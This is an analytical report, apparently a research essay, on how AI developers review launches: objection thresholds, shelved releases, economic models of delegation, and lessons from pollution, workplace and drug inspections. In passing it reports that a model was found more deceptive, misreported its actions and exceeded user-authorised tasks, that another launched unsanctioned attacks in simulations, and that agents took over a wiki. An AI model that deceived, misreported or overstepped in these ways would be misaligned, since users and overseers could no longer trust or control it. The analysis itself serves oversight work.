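Holding a launch only when a set number of testers object could help. Suppose ten testers try each update, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound one and a 40% chance of objecting to a flawed one. If one objection is enough to hold the launch, the company will catch over 99% of flawed updates but also hold 65% of sound ones. If it takes three objections, the company will catch 83% of flawed updates and hold only 7% of sound ones. Testers would need to record their views before talking to each other or seeing the A/B results, because the calculation assumes that they judge independently.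 For a flaw that could kill someone, a single credible objection should still be enough.

### The releases that companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Most of what is public comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would rely on external tools when this was unsafe. The training incident on 20 September was separate and involved a different model.

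The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that works harder to get past obstacles may also get past limits the user wanted it to respect. A product team could honestly present such a model as an improvement because it finishes more tasks.

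Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It is unclear from the interview where that bar is, or whether Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman made the decision. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying system while it investigated why the model had become worse. The company was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so shelving one version delayed the product line by only weeks.

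In April 2025, OpenAI mostly used its tests for deception to track progress, but by September 2026 evidence of deception helped to stop a launch. The promises OpenAI made in 2025 may explain the change, but other things had changed as well. Testers in 2025 had only a vague sense that something was wrong, while reviewers in 2026 could point to a measured decline on particular tests. Agents can also do more damage by exceeding their authority than a chatbot can by flattering people. And OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure after the break-in at Hugging Face, so another public failure would have done it more harm.

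Comparing the new model with the previous one may have made the decision easier, because reviewers can show that a new version is worse without agreeing on how much deception is acceptable. But the old version may not be safe enough either. On the day the shelving became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

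In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for holding back but objects to a private company making the decision at all. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company with so much to lose from a delay might decide differently next time, and its competitors might not hold back. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies can release them. Government reviewers would have less financial reason to approve a launch, but they would need access to the same kind of tests, which OpenAI designed and ran itself in this case.

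Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity. He replies that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and that many people working on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. These replies are reasonable, but a company with a sincere concern can still choose a flattering way to announce it.

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. It supported his argument by suggesting that companies can hold back without being told to. His account is therefore weaker evidence than documentation from reviewers, who could say what they found and how long the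 launch had to wait.

### Which reviews become public

No one can estimate from these cases how often developers put a launch date ahead of a review. Routine reviews seldom make news, and which disputes become public depends heavily on who chooses to talk.

Suppose a developer reviews 200 launches in a year. The reviewers and the product team agree on 190. In eight, the reviewers get a launch delayed or changed over the team's objections, and in two, executives overrule the reviewers. The table compares what the public would hear, on average, from two kinds of source. Unhappy staff reveal half of the overruled reviews and one in eight of the successful ones. A company that wants to look responsible announces half of the successful reviews and admits to one in ten of the overruled ones.

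| | Actual number | Known through staff | Known through the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers prevail | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Executives overrule reviewers | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share of disputes that reviewers lose | 20% | 50% | 5% |

Reviewers appear to lose half of all disputes if we rely on leaks, but to win almost all of them if we rely on announcements. Neither source covers the 190 launches without a dispute. The reports about GPT-4o's testing came through staff, while those about GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse came from the companies, so the apparent improvement between 2024 and 2026 could partly reflect this change in sources.

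The record is also mostly about OpenAI, because its directors fell out with its chief executive, former executives testified under oath in a lawsuit, and the company published a long account of its own mistake. The lack of similar accounts about Anthropic or Google DeepMind is weak evidence that their reviewers prevail more often.

A single case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The test in India showed that a company can bypass a joint board, and the sycophantic update showed that good user ratings can hide a problem. A developer can check its own process for the same weaknesses without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

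Companies also influence when a failure becomes public. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site before independent researchers revealed the takeover (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, saying they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers claim their dismissal will make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, and that OpenAI has defended its decision. It isn't clear that the information related to a safety incident or an overruled review.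 Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has legitimate security reasons to protect.

Even so, other employees may become more cautious about speaking to outsiders. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says that Californian law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but generally not those who go to the press or a private organisation. Without the people who took this less protected route and spoke to the Washington Post, the public would have known that GPT-4o launched on time but not that it was tested in one week.

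## When should review decisions be delegated rather than made centrally?

Many of the disputes over launch dates were about who had the right to decide. A developer can send every launch to a central decision-maker, let each product team decide, or let teams decide within limits. Economists have compared these arrangements since the 1970s, using models in which one side has authority and the other has information, so the evidence in this section is mostly mathematical. None of it measures how review works at an AI developer.

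### One launch and one number

Suppose the only open question about the travel assistant is how widely to release it, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (the widest release that could ever turn out to be safe). The widest safe release for this launch is t. The product team knows t from its own testing. The centre, which sets the rules for all the teams, knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

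The centre wants to release at t, and the team wants to release at t + b, where b is the team's bias. If t is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the team wants to release at 0.5. With the same bias, the team wants to release above 1 when t is above 0.9.

The loss is the square of the distance between the release and t. If t is 0.4, releasing at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.1² = 0.01, and releasing at 0.6 gives four times that. A release that is too narrow gives the same loss as one that is too wide by the same amount, because customers miss out on something that would have been safe. The model also rules out paying a team to accept a narrower release.

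### Four ways to decide

Under a blanket rule, the centre gives every launch the same release. The best single choice is 0.5, with an average loss of 1/12 (about 0.083). This keeps the team's bias out of the decision but also ignores everything the team knows.

The centre could instead ask the team for advice and then decide. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased adviser in this position reveals only a range that contains the true value. If the centre believed exact figures, a team with a t of 0.4 would report 0.5, and the centre would soon learn to discount the team's reports.

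A vaguer report can still be believable. When b is 0.1, the team can credibly say whether t is below or above 0.3. The centre then allows 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the reported range. A team whose t is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between them. Teams with a lower t prefer 0.15 and teams with a higher t prefer 0.65, so they all report truthfully. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 = 0.031.

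With two ranges, the dividing point is 0.5 − 2b. When b reaches 0.25, the lower range disappears and advice conveys nothing. Less biased teams can give more precise advice by using more ranges. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for honesty in language models, lists three ranges for a bias of 0.08, four for 0.04 and seven for 0.01. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof but confirmed the theorem about ranges.

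Under free delegation, the team always chooses t + b, so the loss is always b². When b is 0.1, the loss is 0.010, about a third of the loss under advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In this example, free delegation also beats the blanket rule until b reaches about 0.29.

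Finally, the centre can let the team choose anything up to a cap. Bengt Holmström introduced this kind of problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that the best cap is the release the centre would choose if it knew only that the cap was restricting the team. Here that is 1 − b. When b is 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and it restricts the team only when t is above 0.8. In those cases t averages 0.9, the same as the cap. The average loss is b² − 4b³/3.

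| Arrangement | Loss when b = 0.1 | Loss when b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket rule of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Advice to a central decider | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Free delegation | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegation up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

When the bias is small, delegation provides nearly all the benefit and the cap adds little. When the bias is large, delegation is worthwhile only with a cap, because without one it is worse than a blanket rule. The cap in that case is 0.7, and it restricts the team in 60% of launches.

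These results don't depend entirely on t being equally likely to take any value. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) found that when the bias is small, a limit of this kind is best for almost all common distributions, and that completely free delegation is never best. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), they gave conditions under which the centre should permit a single unbroken range of choices, and showed that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

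The results depend on the team reporting strategically. If the team told the truth, a central decider would release at exactly t and lose nothing. Real people fall between full honesty and purely strategic reporting. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites several experiments in which people revealed more than the theory predicts, even when they would never meet again. Advice at a developer may therefore work better than the 0.031 figure suggests, especially between colleagues who expect to keep working together.

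### A limit above which teams need approval

In the model, a team cannot exceed its cap, but a real developer would more likely let the team ask for central approval to do so. Many companies handle investments this way, with division managers approving those up to a certain size and sending larger ones to a superior.

The approval step is only useful if the reviewers learn something beyond the request itself. When b is 0.1 and a team asks for more than 0.9, the centre can infer that t is above 0.8. If it learns nothing else, its best response is to allow 0.9, which is the same limit the cap would set without a review.

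Now suppose that a review reveals t exactly, and that the centre then allows exactly t. A team will ask for review only if t is above the limit. If t is slightly below the limit, the team does better to take the full limit without a review, so launches will cluster at the limit. With the limit at 0.9, reviewers see 10% of launches, and the loss falls from 0.0087 to 0.0083. With the limit at 0.7, they see 30%, and the loss falls to 0.0063.

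These gains are modest because a team with a bias of 0.1 does little damage when left alone. For a team with a bias of 0.3, a limit of 0.7 with reviews above it reduces the loss to 0.045, compared with 0.054 under the hard cap. As the centre lowers the limit, each additional review reduces the loss by about the square of the team's bias, which is 0.01 for the first team and 0.09 for the second. A developer with few reviewers should therefore lower the limit for the more biased team first, since each review there reduces the loss by nine times as much.

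A single number describes a launch only crudely, but the same idea works with a list of permitted changes. A product team might be free to change the assistant's wording, its layout and the number of trial users, but need approval before letting the assistant spend money. As with Microsoft's questionnaire, the need for approval would then depend on facts about the launch rather than the team's opinion of the risk.

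### Can the centre keep its promise?

Delegation below the limit requires the centre not to intervene, even when it could get a better result by doing so. If a team with a bias of 0.1 asks for 0.5, the centre can work out that t is 0.4 and would like to allow only that much. But if it cuts the request, the next team will ask for more than it wants, and the centre will have to rely on vague advice again.

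In Alonso and Matouschek's 2004 model, the centre has a reason to keep its promises because it faces a long series of agents who can see how it treated earlier ones. Suppose that after one broken promise, teams never again trust the centre with anything more precise than advice. If a team's bias, b, is 0.1, the centre gains 0.01 on the launch where it breaks its promise and loses about 0.022 on every later one. It should keep its promise if it values each launch at least 31% as much as the one before. If b is 0.3, the gain is 0.09 and the loss on each later launch is only 0.029, so the centre must value each launch at least 75% as much as the one before. A promise of freedom is therefore hardest to keep with the most biased teams, which are also the ones that most need a limit.

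Keeping a veto in reserve can cause a similar problem. Dessein found that retaining a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a difficulty for safety reviews, which often exist to provide a veto. However, the result comes from models in which an ordinary mistake causes losses but not a catastrophe. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, suggest that a superior can build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. A developer could apply this by listing in advance the findings that will make it step in below the limit, such as evidence that a feature exposes private data.

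### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. When a superior is poorly informed and her subordinate knows more, she keeps formal authority but he has real authority. She usually approves what he recommends because changing it is more likely to make the decision worse than better.

The distinction between formal and real authority helps in reading the companies' governance documents, which mostly describe formal authority. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designate decides whether to launch a model covered by the Preparedness Framework. If that person has ten minutes for a decision and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has spent a week on it, SAG may have most of the real authority. If SAG has read only a summary from the product team, the product team may have more real authority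 than either.

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and two are common at AI developers. One is overload. A superior who oversees more teams has less time to learn about each, so she approves more proposals that she would have rejected if she had understood them. If a reviewer's caseload doubles, she has less power in practice, even though her formal power to block proposals hasn't changed.

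Fast model releases also weaken central review, even when executives want it to work. If a better product will soon replace the one under review, each week of investigation uses up much of its value, so the superior investigates briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate might deliberately propose a project late if his superior would dislike it, and that a superior who suspects this should look at late proposals more closely, despite the pressure to hurry. They didn't work this idea out formally, but it is a sensible warning for reviewers.

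An uninformed centre can sometimes still block a harmful project, though. Most of the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project does the superior no harm, but in a footnote Aghion and Tirole consider what happens if one possible project would cause a definite loss. If the subordinate can prove facts about his proposal, the superior can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. She still doesn't know which of the remaining projects is best, and she lets him choose among them.

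Google DeepMind's councils don't need to know how to build a model to refuse its release until somebody has shown that the risk is acceptable. This is close to the logic of a safety case. It works only if the councils can verify the evidence, so the record of a test that an outside engineer can rerun counts as proof, but a product team's statement that it feels confident does not.

### Checking can encourage a team or discourage it

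In Aghion and Tirole's model, both the superior and the subordinate have to make an effort to learn which project is best. The subordinate benefits from his effort only when his choice is adopted, so the more often his superior investigates and imposes her own choice, the less reason he has to investigate.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the right release plan is worth 100 units to the centre, and the plan the team prefers is worth 70 on average. If neither side learns enough to make a plan, nothing launches and the value is zero. A team that the centre never overrules works out a plan 80% of the time, and its effort falls in proportion to how often the centre intervenes.

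| How often the centre learns the facts itself | How often the team does | Average value to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 56.0 |
| 20% | 64% | 55.8 |
| 50% | 40% | 64.0 |

In this example, the centre is slightly worse off learning the facts about a fifth of launches than learning nothing, even though its investigations use no resources. The value would have risen to 64.8 if the team had not reduced its effort. A little central checking can therefore be worse than either none or a lot.

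The section on what product teams know concluded nearly the opposite, that audits encourage teams to be honest. Aghion and Tirole explain the difference. In models of auditing, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as lying about income on a tax return, and more checking improves behaviour. In their model, nobody knows at the start which project is best, so checking means second-guessing the subordinate's judgement. Reviewers can safely check whether a team ran the required tests and answered the questionnaire truthfully. They should be more reluctant to redesign the rollout plan of a team that has done both.

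A team that can be overruled may also share less. Suppose the reviewers' plan would give the team half the benefit of its own plan, and the team gets its own plan 64% of the time when the reviewers know nothing. The team then does better by keeping quiet, since 64% is more than half. If the team had the final say, better-informed reviewers could only help it, so it would have no reason to hide anything. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this second result would hold in a richer model. Still, it suggests that an adviser who can't block a launch may learn things that a reviewer with that power won't, and a developer could use both.

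Ball and Gao examine how a principal should limit an agent's choices when the agent must first make an effort to learn. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule sets a cap and also excludes some choices in the middle of the permitted range, including the one an uninformed agent would prefer. With b at 0.1, a team that had done no testing would pick 0.6, the average t plus its bias. A rule that permitted narrower and wider releases but nothing near 0.6 would give that team a reason to test, because without testing it would have to settle for a release it liked less. A team that knew t was 0.2 could still choose 0.3.

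A developer would be unwise to copy this directly, because a team that hasn't tested its product might choose the wider release. It would be safer to make the default release for an untested product narrower than the team wants, so that the team has a reason to investigate and can get a wider release if its findings support one.

A developer can also let a team go ahead without prior approval but keep the power to stop it later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Suppose stopping a launch would lose the developer 5 units of value. The centre will step in if it expects to prevent a loss of 8 and leave the team alone if it expects to prevent a loss of 2. The team keeps more initiative than if it needed permission first, and the centre keeps control over the worst mistakes. Non-blocking review works this way, so it suits only launches that the developer can reverse.

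### When one kind of mistake is much worse

The squared-error model assumes that a release that is 0.1 too wide is as bad as one that is 0.1 too narrow. This assumption is tolerable for a new layout, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

If releasing too widely is 25 times as bad as releasing too narrowly by the same amount, and b is still only 0.1, the best blanket rule falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

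| Arrangement | Loss with equal costs | Loss when too wide costs 25 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Best blanket rule | 0.083 | 0.23 |
| Free delegation | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| Delegation up to the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.15 |

When releasing too widely and releasing too narrowly were equally harmful, free delegation was far better than a blanket rule. Now that releasing too widely is more harmful, free delegation is slightly worse than the rule, even though the team is no more biased, and the best cap drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If releasing too widely is 100 times as harmful, the centre should give the team no discretion and hold every launch to about 0.09.

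The change is even sharper if any release past t causes disaster, because a team with any bias goes past t whenever it has a free choice. Aghion and Tirole say that the possibility of very bad decisions is a reason for a principal to keep formal authority. This supports the frontier frameworks' practice of reserving their biggest decisions for executives.

This also helps assess the economists' prediction that companies will delegate innovative decisions, since the centre has little experience of them and depends most on the subordinate's initiative. Microsoft and Meta do roughly the reverse, sending novel risks to specialists or human reviewers. The companies seem to be right where the potential harm is large, because a mistake matters more than lost initiative. For a novel but harmless feature, the economists have the better argument, because central review mostly wastes time.

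A developer can also delegate more when complaints and monitoring will soon reveal a bad decision. It can't learn much from the results when the harm is rare or takes years to appear. Aghion and Tirole relay an account of a similar division at General Electric in the 1980s. The head office reportedly left established businesses alone and relied on strict financial incentives, but stayed closely involved in newer fields such as aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good performance was harder to measure.

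### Unknown bias

The formulas assume that the centre knows b. No developer can look it up, but a rough guess is good enough in this model.

Suppose half the teams have a bias of 0.1 and half have a bias of 0.3, and the centre can't tell which is which. The best single cap is about 0.78, which gives an average loss of 0.033. Giving each team the best cap for its bias would reduce the average loss to 0.031. If the centre thinks a team's bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, it will set the cap at 0.9 and lose 0.063. The loss would have been 0.054 with the best cap for that team, but 0.063 is still less than the loss under a blanket rule or free delegation.

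The single cap is hardest on careful teams. A team with a bias of 0.1 has a loss of 0.011, slightly more than it would have with no cap. Sorting teams by their records would help, provided that someone outside the team supplies the records. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which models how much decision-making authority an organisation should give an AI system, proposes that trust should depend mainly on externally validated evidence and much less on the system's own statements of confidence. The same principle seems sensible for product teams. A team should get a higher cap if its last ten low-risk declarations survived an audit, but not merely because it describes itself as careful.

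A team's bias also changes from launch to launch. A team that is normally patient may want a much wider release in the week before a competitor's event. A fixed limit handles this better than a limit based on the team's usual behaviour.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates two traditions in the theory. In one, people can withhold facts but not lie about them, and in the other, which includes Sobel and Crawford's model, they can say anything without penalty. An intake questionnaire backed by audits falls between the two, because a false answer carries some risk. Advice should therefore be more informative at a developer that checks answers than in the table above, so the case for delegating is weaker there.

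### Launches that affect each other

A product team makes good review decisions only for its own product. One team may give a travel assistant access to email while another gives it a way to pay. Each change could be acceptable alone, but together they could let a stranger spend a customer's money by emailing instructions to the assistant. Neither team has tested the combination. Each has only part of the information needed to judge it, and only central reviewers are in a position to collect the rest.

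Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, studied a principal and an agent who face two connected decisions. When the decisions are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other desirable, the principal can gain by giving the agent control over one, because the agent then communicates better. When they are substitutes, the principal should never share control, because doing so makes communication worse.

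For a developer with a fixed tolerance for risk, an assistant's permissions and its number of users look like substitutes. The more the assistant can do without asking, the fewer people should have it at first. If Alonso's result carries over, the centre should decide both, or set one limit on the combination, rather than decide permissions and leave the number of users to the team. For example, it could let the team choose freely up to 1,000 users if the assistant can make payments and up to 100,000 if it can't.

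### Who is the principal?

All of this assumes that the central decision-maker wants t, but at an AI company that person is often an executive who also wants the launch to go ahead.

Suppose the board wants t, the chief executive wants t + 0.2, and the product team wants t + 0.3. The chief executive considers the team only slightly too eager, so he sets a loose cap of 1.1. The board's loss is then 0.081, almost as large as under the blanket rule, which ignores everything the team knows. If the board had set the cap itself at 0.7, its loss would have been 0.054. If the chief executive had the same bias as the team, he would set no cap, and the board's loss would be 0.090.

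The company might look harmonious from inside, because the team would share information freely with an executive who wanted the same thing, launches would seldom be late, and people would rarely overrule each other. Having few disputes between executives and product teams is therefore poor evidence that a company is delegating well.

This moves the problem up to the board, which can also lack real authority. Aghion and Tirole begin with a chain in which shareholders have little control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. OpenAI's directors were in this position when they relied on Sam Altman's summary of what the joint safety board had approved. They had the formal authority to remove him, and used it, but they had lacked the information to control the launches.

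Many developers lack even the formal arrangement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies on whether they had an established board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety risks. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%, and no other company scored above 25%. The paper counts Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as oversight outside the board. The scores are based on what companies have published, so they describe formal authority better than real authority.

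One remedy is to separate the people who gather the facts from those who decide. Stix and colleagues propose a scheme for internal deployments in which the Internal Deployment Team would report and an independent overseeing board would decide. The board's independence would make its decisions less biased, but its control would depend on the team's report. If the staff who wrote that report answered to the chief executive, he could keep much of the real authority even if he did not vote.

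An intermediary with the right bias can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials are biased in opposite directions, the minister can do better than by hearing from the junior directly. For some levels of disagreement, using the intermediary even beats delegating the decision, which reverses Dessein's result. A safety reviewer who is somewhat more cautious than the board could be the intermediary between the board and an eager product team. She would be useful partly because she disagreed with both, so a company would lose this benefit if it hired only reviewers who shared its executives' appetite for risk.

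The board may not be the right principal either. Directors answer for the company, but people outside it bear much of the harm from a dangerous release. Aghion and Tirole cite legal scholars who argue that a principal with the power to intervene should also be liable when the agent can't pay for the damage. On one view they describe, directors should be held more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they have more real control over each. This would apply to a frontier developer whose board considers only a handful of major models a year. Liability would bring the directors' idea of t closer to the public's, though a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

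### Models of AI developers

A short search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that models product teams and safety reviewers inside an AI developer in this way, so applying the older results to these companies is an inference. The broad ranking is more reliable than any of the numbers, because nobody has measured t or b for a real launch.

The closest recent work studies somewhat different relationships. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use the same squared-error loss and unknown bias, but their agent is the AI system itself, and the designer decides what it may do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies the release of frontier models that can find software vulnerabilities, weighing drawbacks such as delay. It appears to treat the developer as a single player, which leaves out disagreement between the people who built the model and those who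 reviewed it.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) addresses the practical question more directly, though without a formal model. It draws on administrative law, the rules under which legislatures hand decisions to agencies. A developer might let an AI system propose the threshold for a full risk evaluation, or decide where to direct limited red teaming, if people gave it clear enough guidance and required it to follow a set process. An accountable person might still need to accept or reject the proposed threshold.

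That arrangement leaves formal authority with a human, but Aghion and Tirole's argument applies directly. A person who signs hundreds of recommendations that she has no time to investigate will approve nearly all of them, so the AI system will have the real authority. The volume of AI work creates strong pressure in this direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies have tens of thousands of AI agents working on research at a time, and cites an OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. It warns of a process that could end with no human directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising the work. A developer that wants people to keep control of these reviews would have to limit how many each person signs, or give reviewers an independent way to learn the facts.

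## What do other inspection systems show about rules and discretion?

Nobody has published a measurement of how well an AI developer's review rules work, so the delegation models have no direct test. But researchers have run experiments and analysed records in older inspection systems, and official investigators have examined what went wrong when Boeing's own employees helped certify its aircraft. Regulators run most of these systems, and they have two advantages that an AI developer's reviewers lack. They work outside the firms they inspect, and they can look back on years of injuries, side effects or pollution readings.

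### Factory inspections in Gujarat

Officials at the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat normally choose which industrial plants to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The sample was 960 plants, and the project ran from 2009 to 2011, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments.

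The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly better than the others. Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were twice as likely to be inspected and cited for a violation, but no more likely to be penalized. The random visits found few extreme polluters, and extreme polluters bore most of the cost of enforcement. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the control group.

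To estimate the value of the officials' judgement, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator and the plants respond to each other, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. When free to choose, the officials concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. The factor of three depends on the model being right about how plants behave. The weak response to the extra inspections is a firmer finding because it comes directly from the experiment.

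The officials with discretion were the inspectors, whose counterpart at an AI developer is the central review team. The result supports letting experienced reviewers use what they know about a team's record to choose which launches to examine closely, instead of dividing their time equally among launches. It does not support letting product teams approve their own launches.

The lack of penalties also affects the earlier audit calculation. If a team caught making a false declaration only has to go through the review it tried to avoid, teams have a reason to be honest only when reviewers audit every declaration. Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% would then achieve very little, much as in Gujarat.

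A developer's reviewers are in a weaker position than Gujarat's officials in one respect, because a regulator can fine a plant without losing revenue. But the reviewers have better access to information. They can read a product's code and logs whenever the developer's executives allow it, while a pollution inspector learns little about a plant's emissions between visits.

### Workplace inspections and predicted risk

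Random inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reduced serious workplace injuries. One OSHA programme listed workplaces with high reported injury rates and chose some at random for inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the workplaces that were chosen with those that were not. Each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction from about 27.

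One plausible reason for the difference from Gujarat is that OSHA chose randomly from a list of places it already had reason to worry about. The two regulators also had different powers and problems, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits a sensible practice for a review team, which is to screen launches by risk first and then choose randomly among those that look similar.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. Choosing the workplaces where inspections were expected to avert the most injuries would have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual inspections did. Simply choosing the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well.

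That second result is useful for the priority formula because it means OSHA could have ranked workplaces almost as well without estimating how likely each inspection was to succeed. This may not hold for AI launches. An inspector who finds an unguarded machine knows how to fix it, but reviewers may have no good remedy for a model's most dangerous behaviour, so the chance that a review succeeds probably varies more between launches than the chance that an inspection succeeds varies between factories.

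*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' article in The Regulatory Review arguing for the policy, notes that agencies can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they oversee. An AI developer with a long review queue is in a similar position and could try the same method. However, the doubling is an estimate, based on past data, of what OSHA could have achieved. Once employers know that a high reported injury rate brings an inspector, they have a reason to report fewer injuries, though OSHA's inspectors limit this problem by checking a workplace's injury records when they visit. Product teams would have the same reason to understate risks in their intake answers, and a model trained on honest answers would become less accurate as they did.

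The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Johnson and colleagues could train their model because employers had been counting the same kinds of injury for years. Few developers could say how many serious incidents each of last year's launches caused, and the most concerning harms from frontier models may never have happened.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States, has had target review times, now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. It accepted the targets in return for fees from drug companies that would fund more reviewers. The FDA was supposed to meet the targets for 90% of drugs, and it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding if it failed.

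Reviewers responded to the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new system, a priority drug still waiting was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the chance of approval had fallen by a factor of twelve. No such peak existed before 1992, and when the FDA's deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it.

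The dispute is over whether the rush made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials found mistakes in their data. Carpenter acknowledged them but said the FDA's own records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others.

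Fifteen per cent of 88 drugs is only about 13. If four of those had been misclassified, the rate would have dropped to 10%, so the result depended heavily on whose dates were right. Later studies used different samples and did not settle the argument.

| Study | Drugs | Were approvals near the deadline linked to later safety problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected | 88 near the deadline, plus others | Yes, 15% against 5% |
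| Carpenter and colleagues (2012) | 337 | Yes, for withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts |
| FDA staff (2017) | 219 | No |
| Downing and others (2017) | 222 | Yes, nearly twice the rate of safety events |

In the 2012 study, drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The first ratio would raise a 5% risk to about 15%, close to the corrected figures from 2008.

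*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) reports the contrary result. The researchers used an internal FDA database of drugs submitted from late 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, explains that they could not predict later warnings or withdrawals from how close to its target date the FDA had approved a drug. The agency's staff know their own records best, but they were also assessing their employer, and two of them had helped write the FDA's objection in 2008. With only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings to study, they could easily have missed a real effect.

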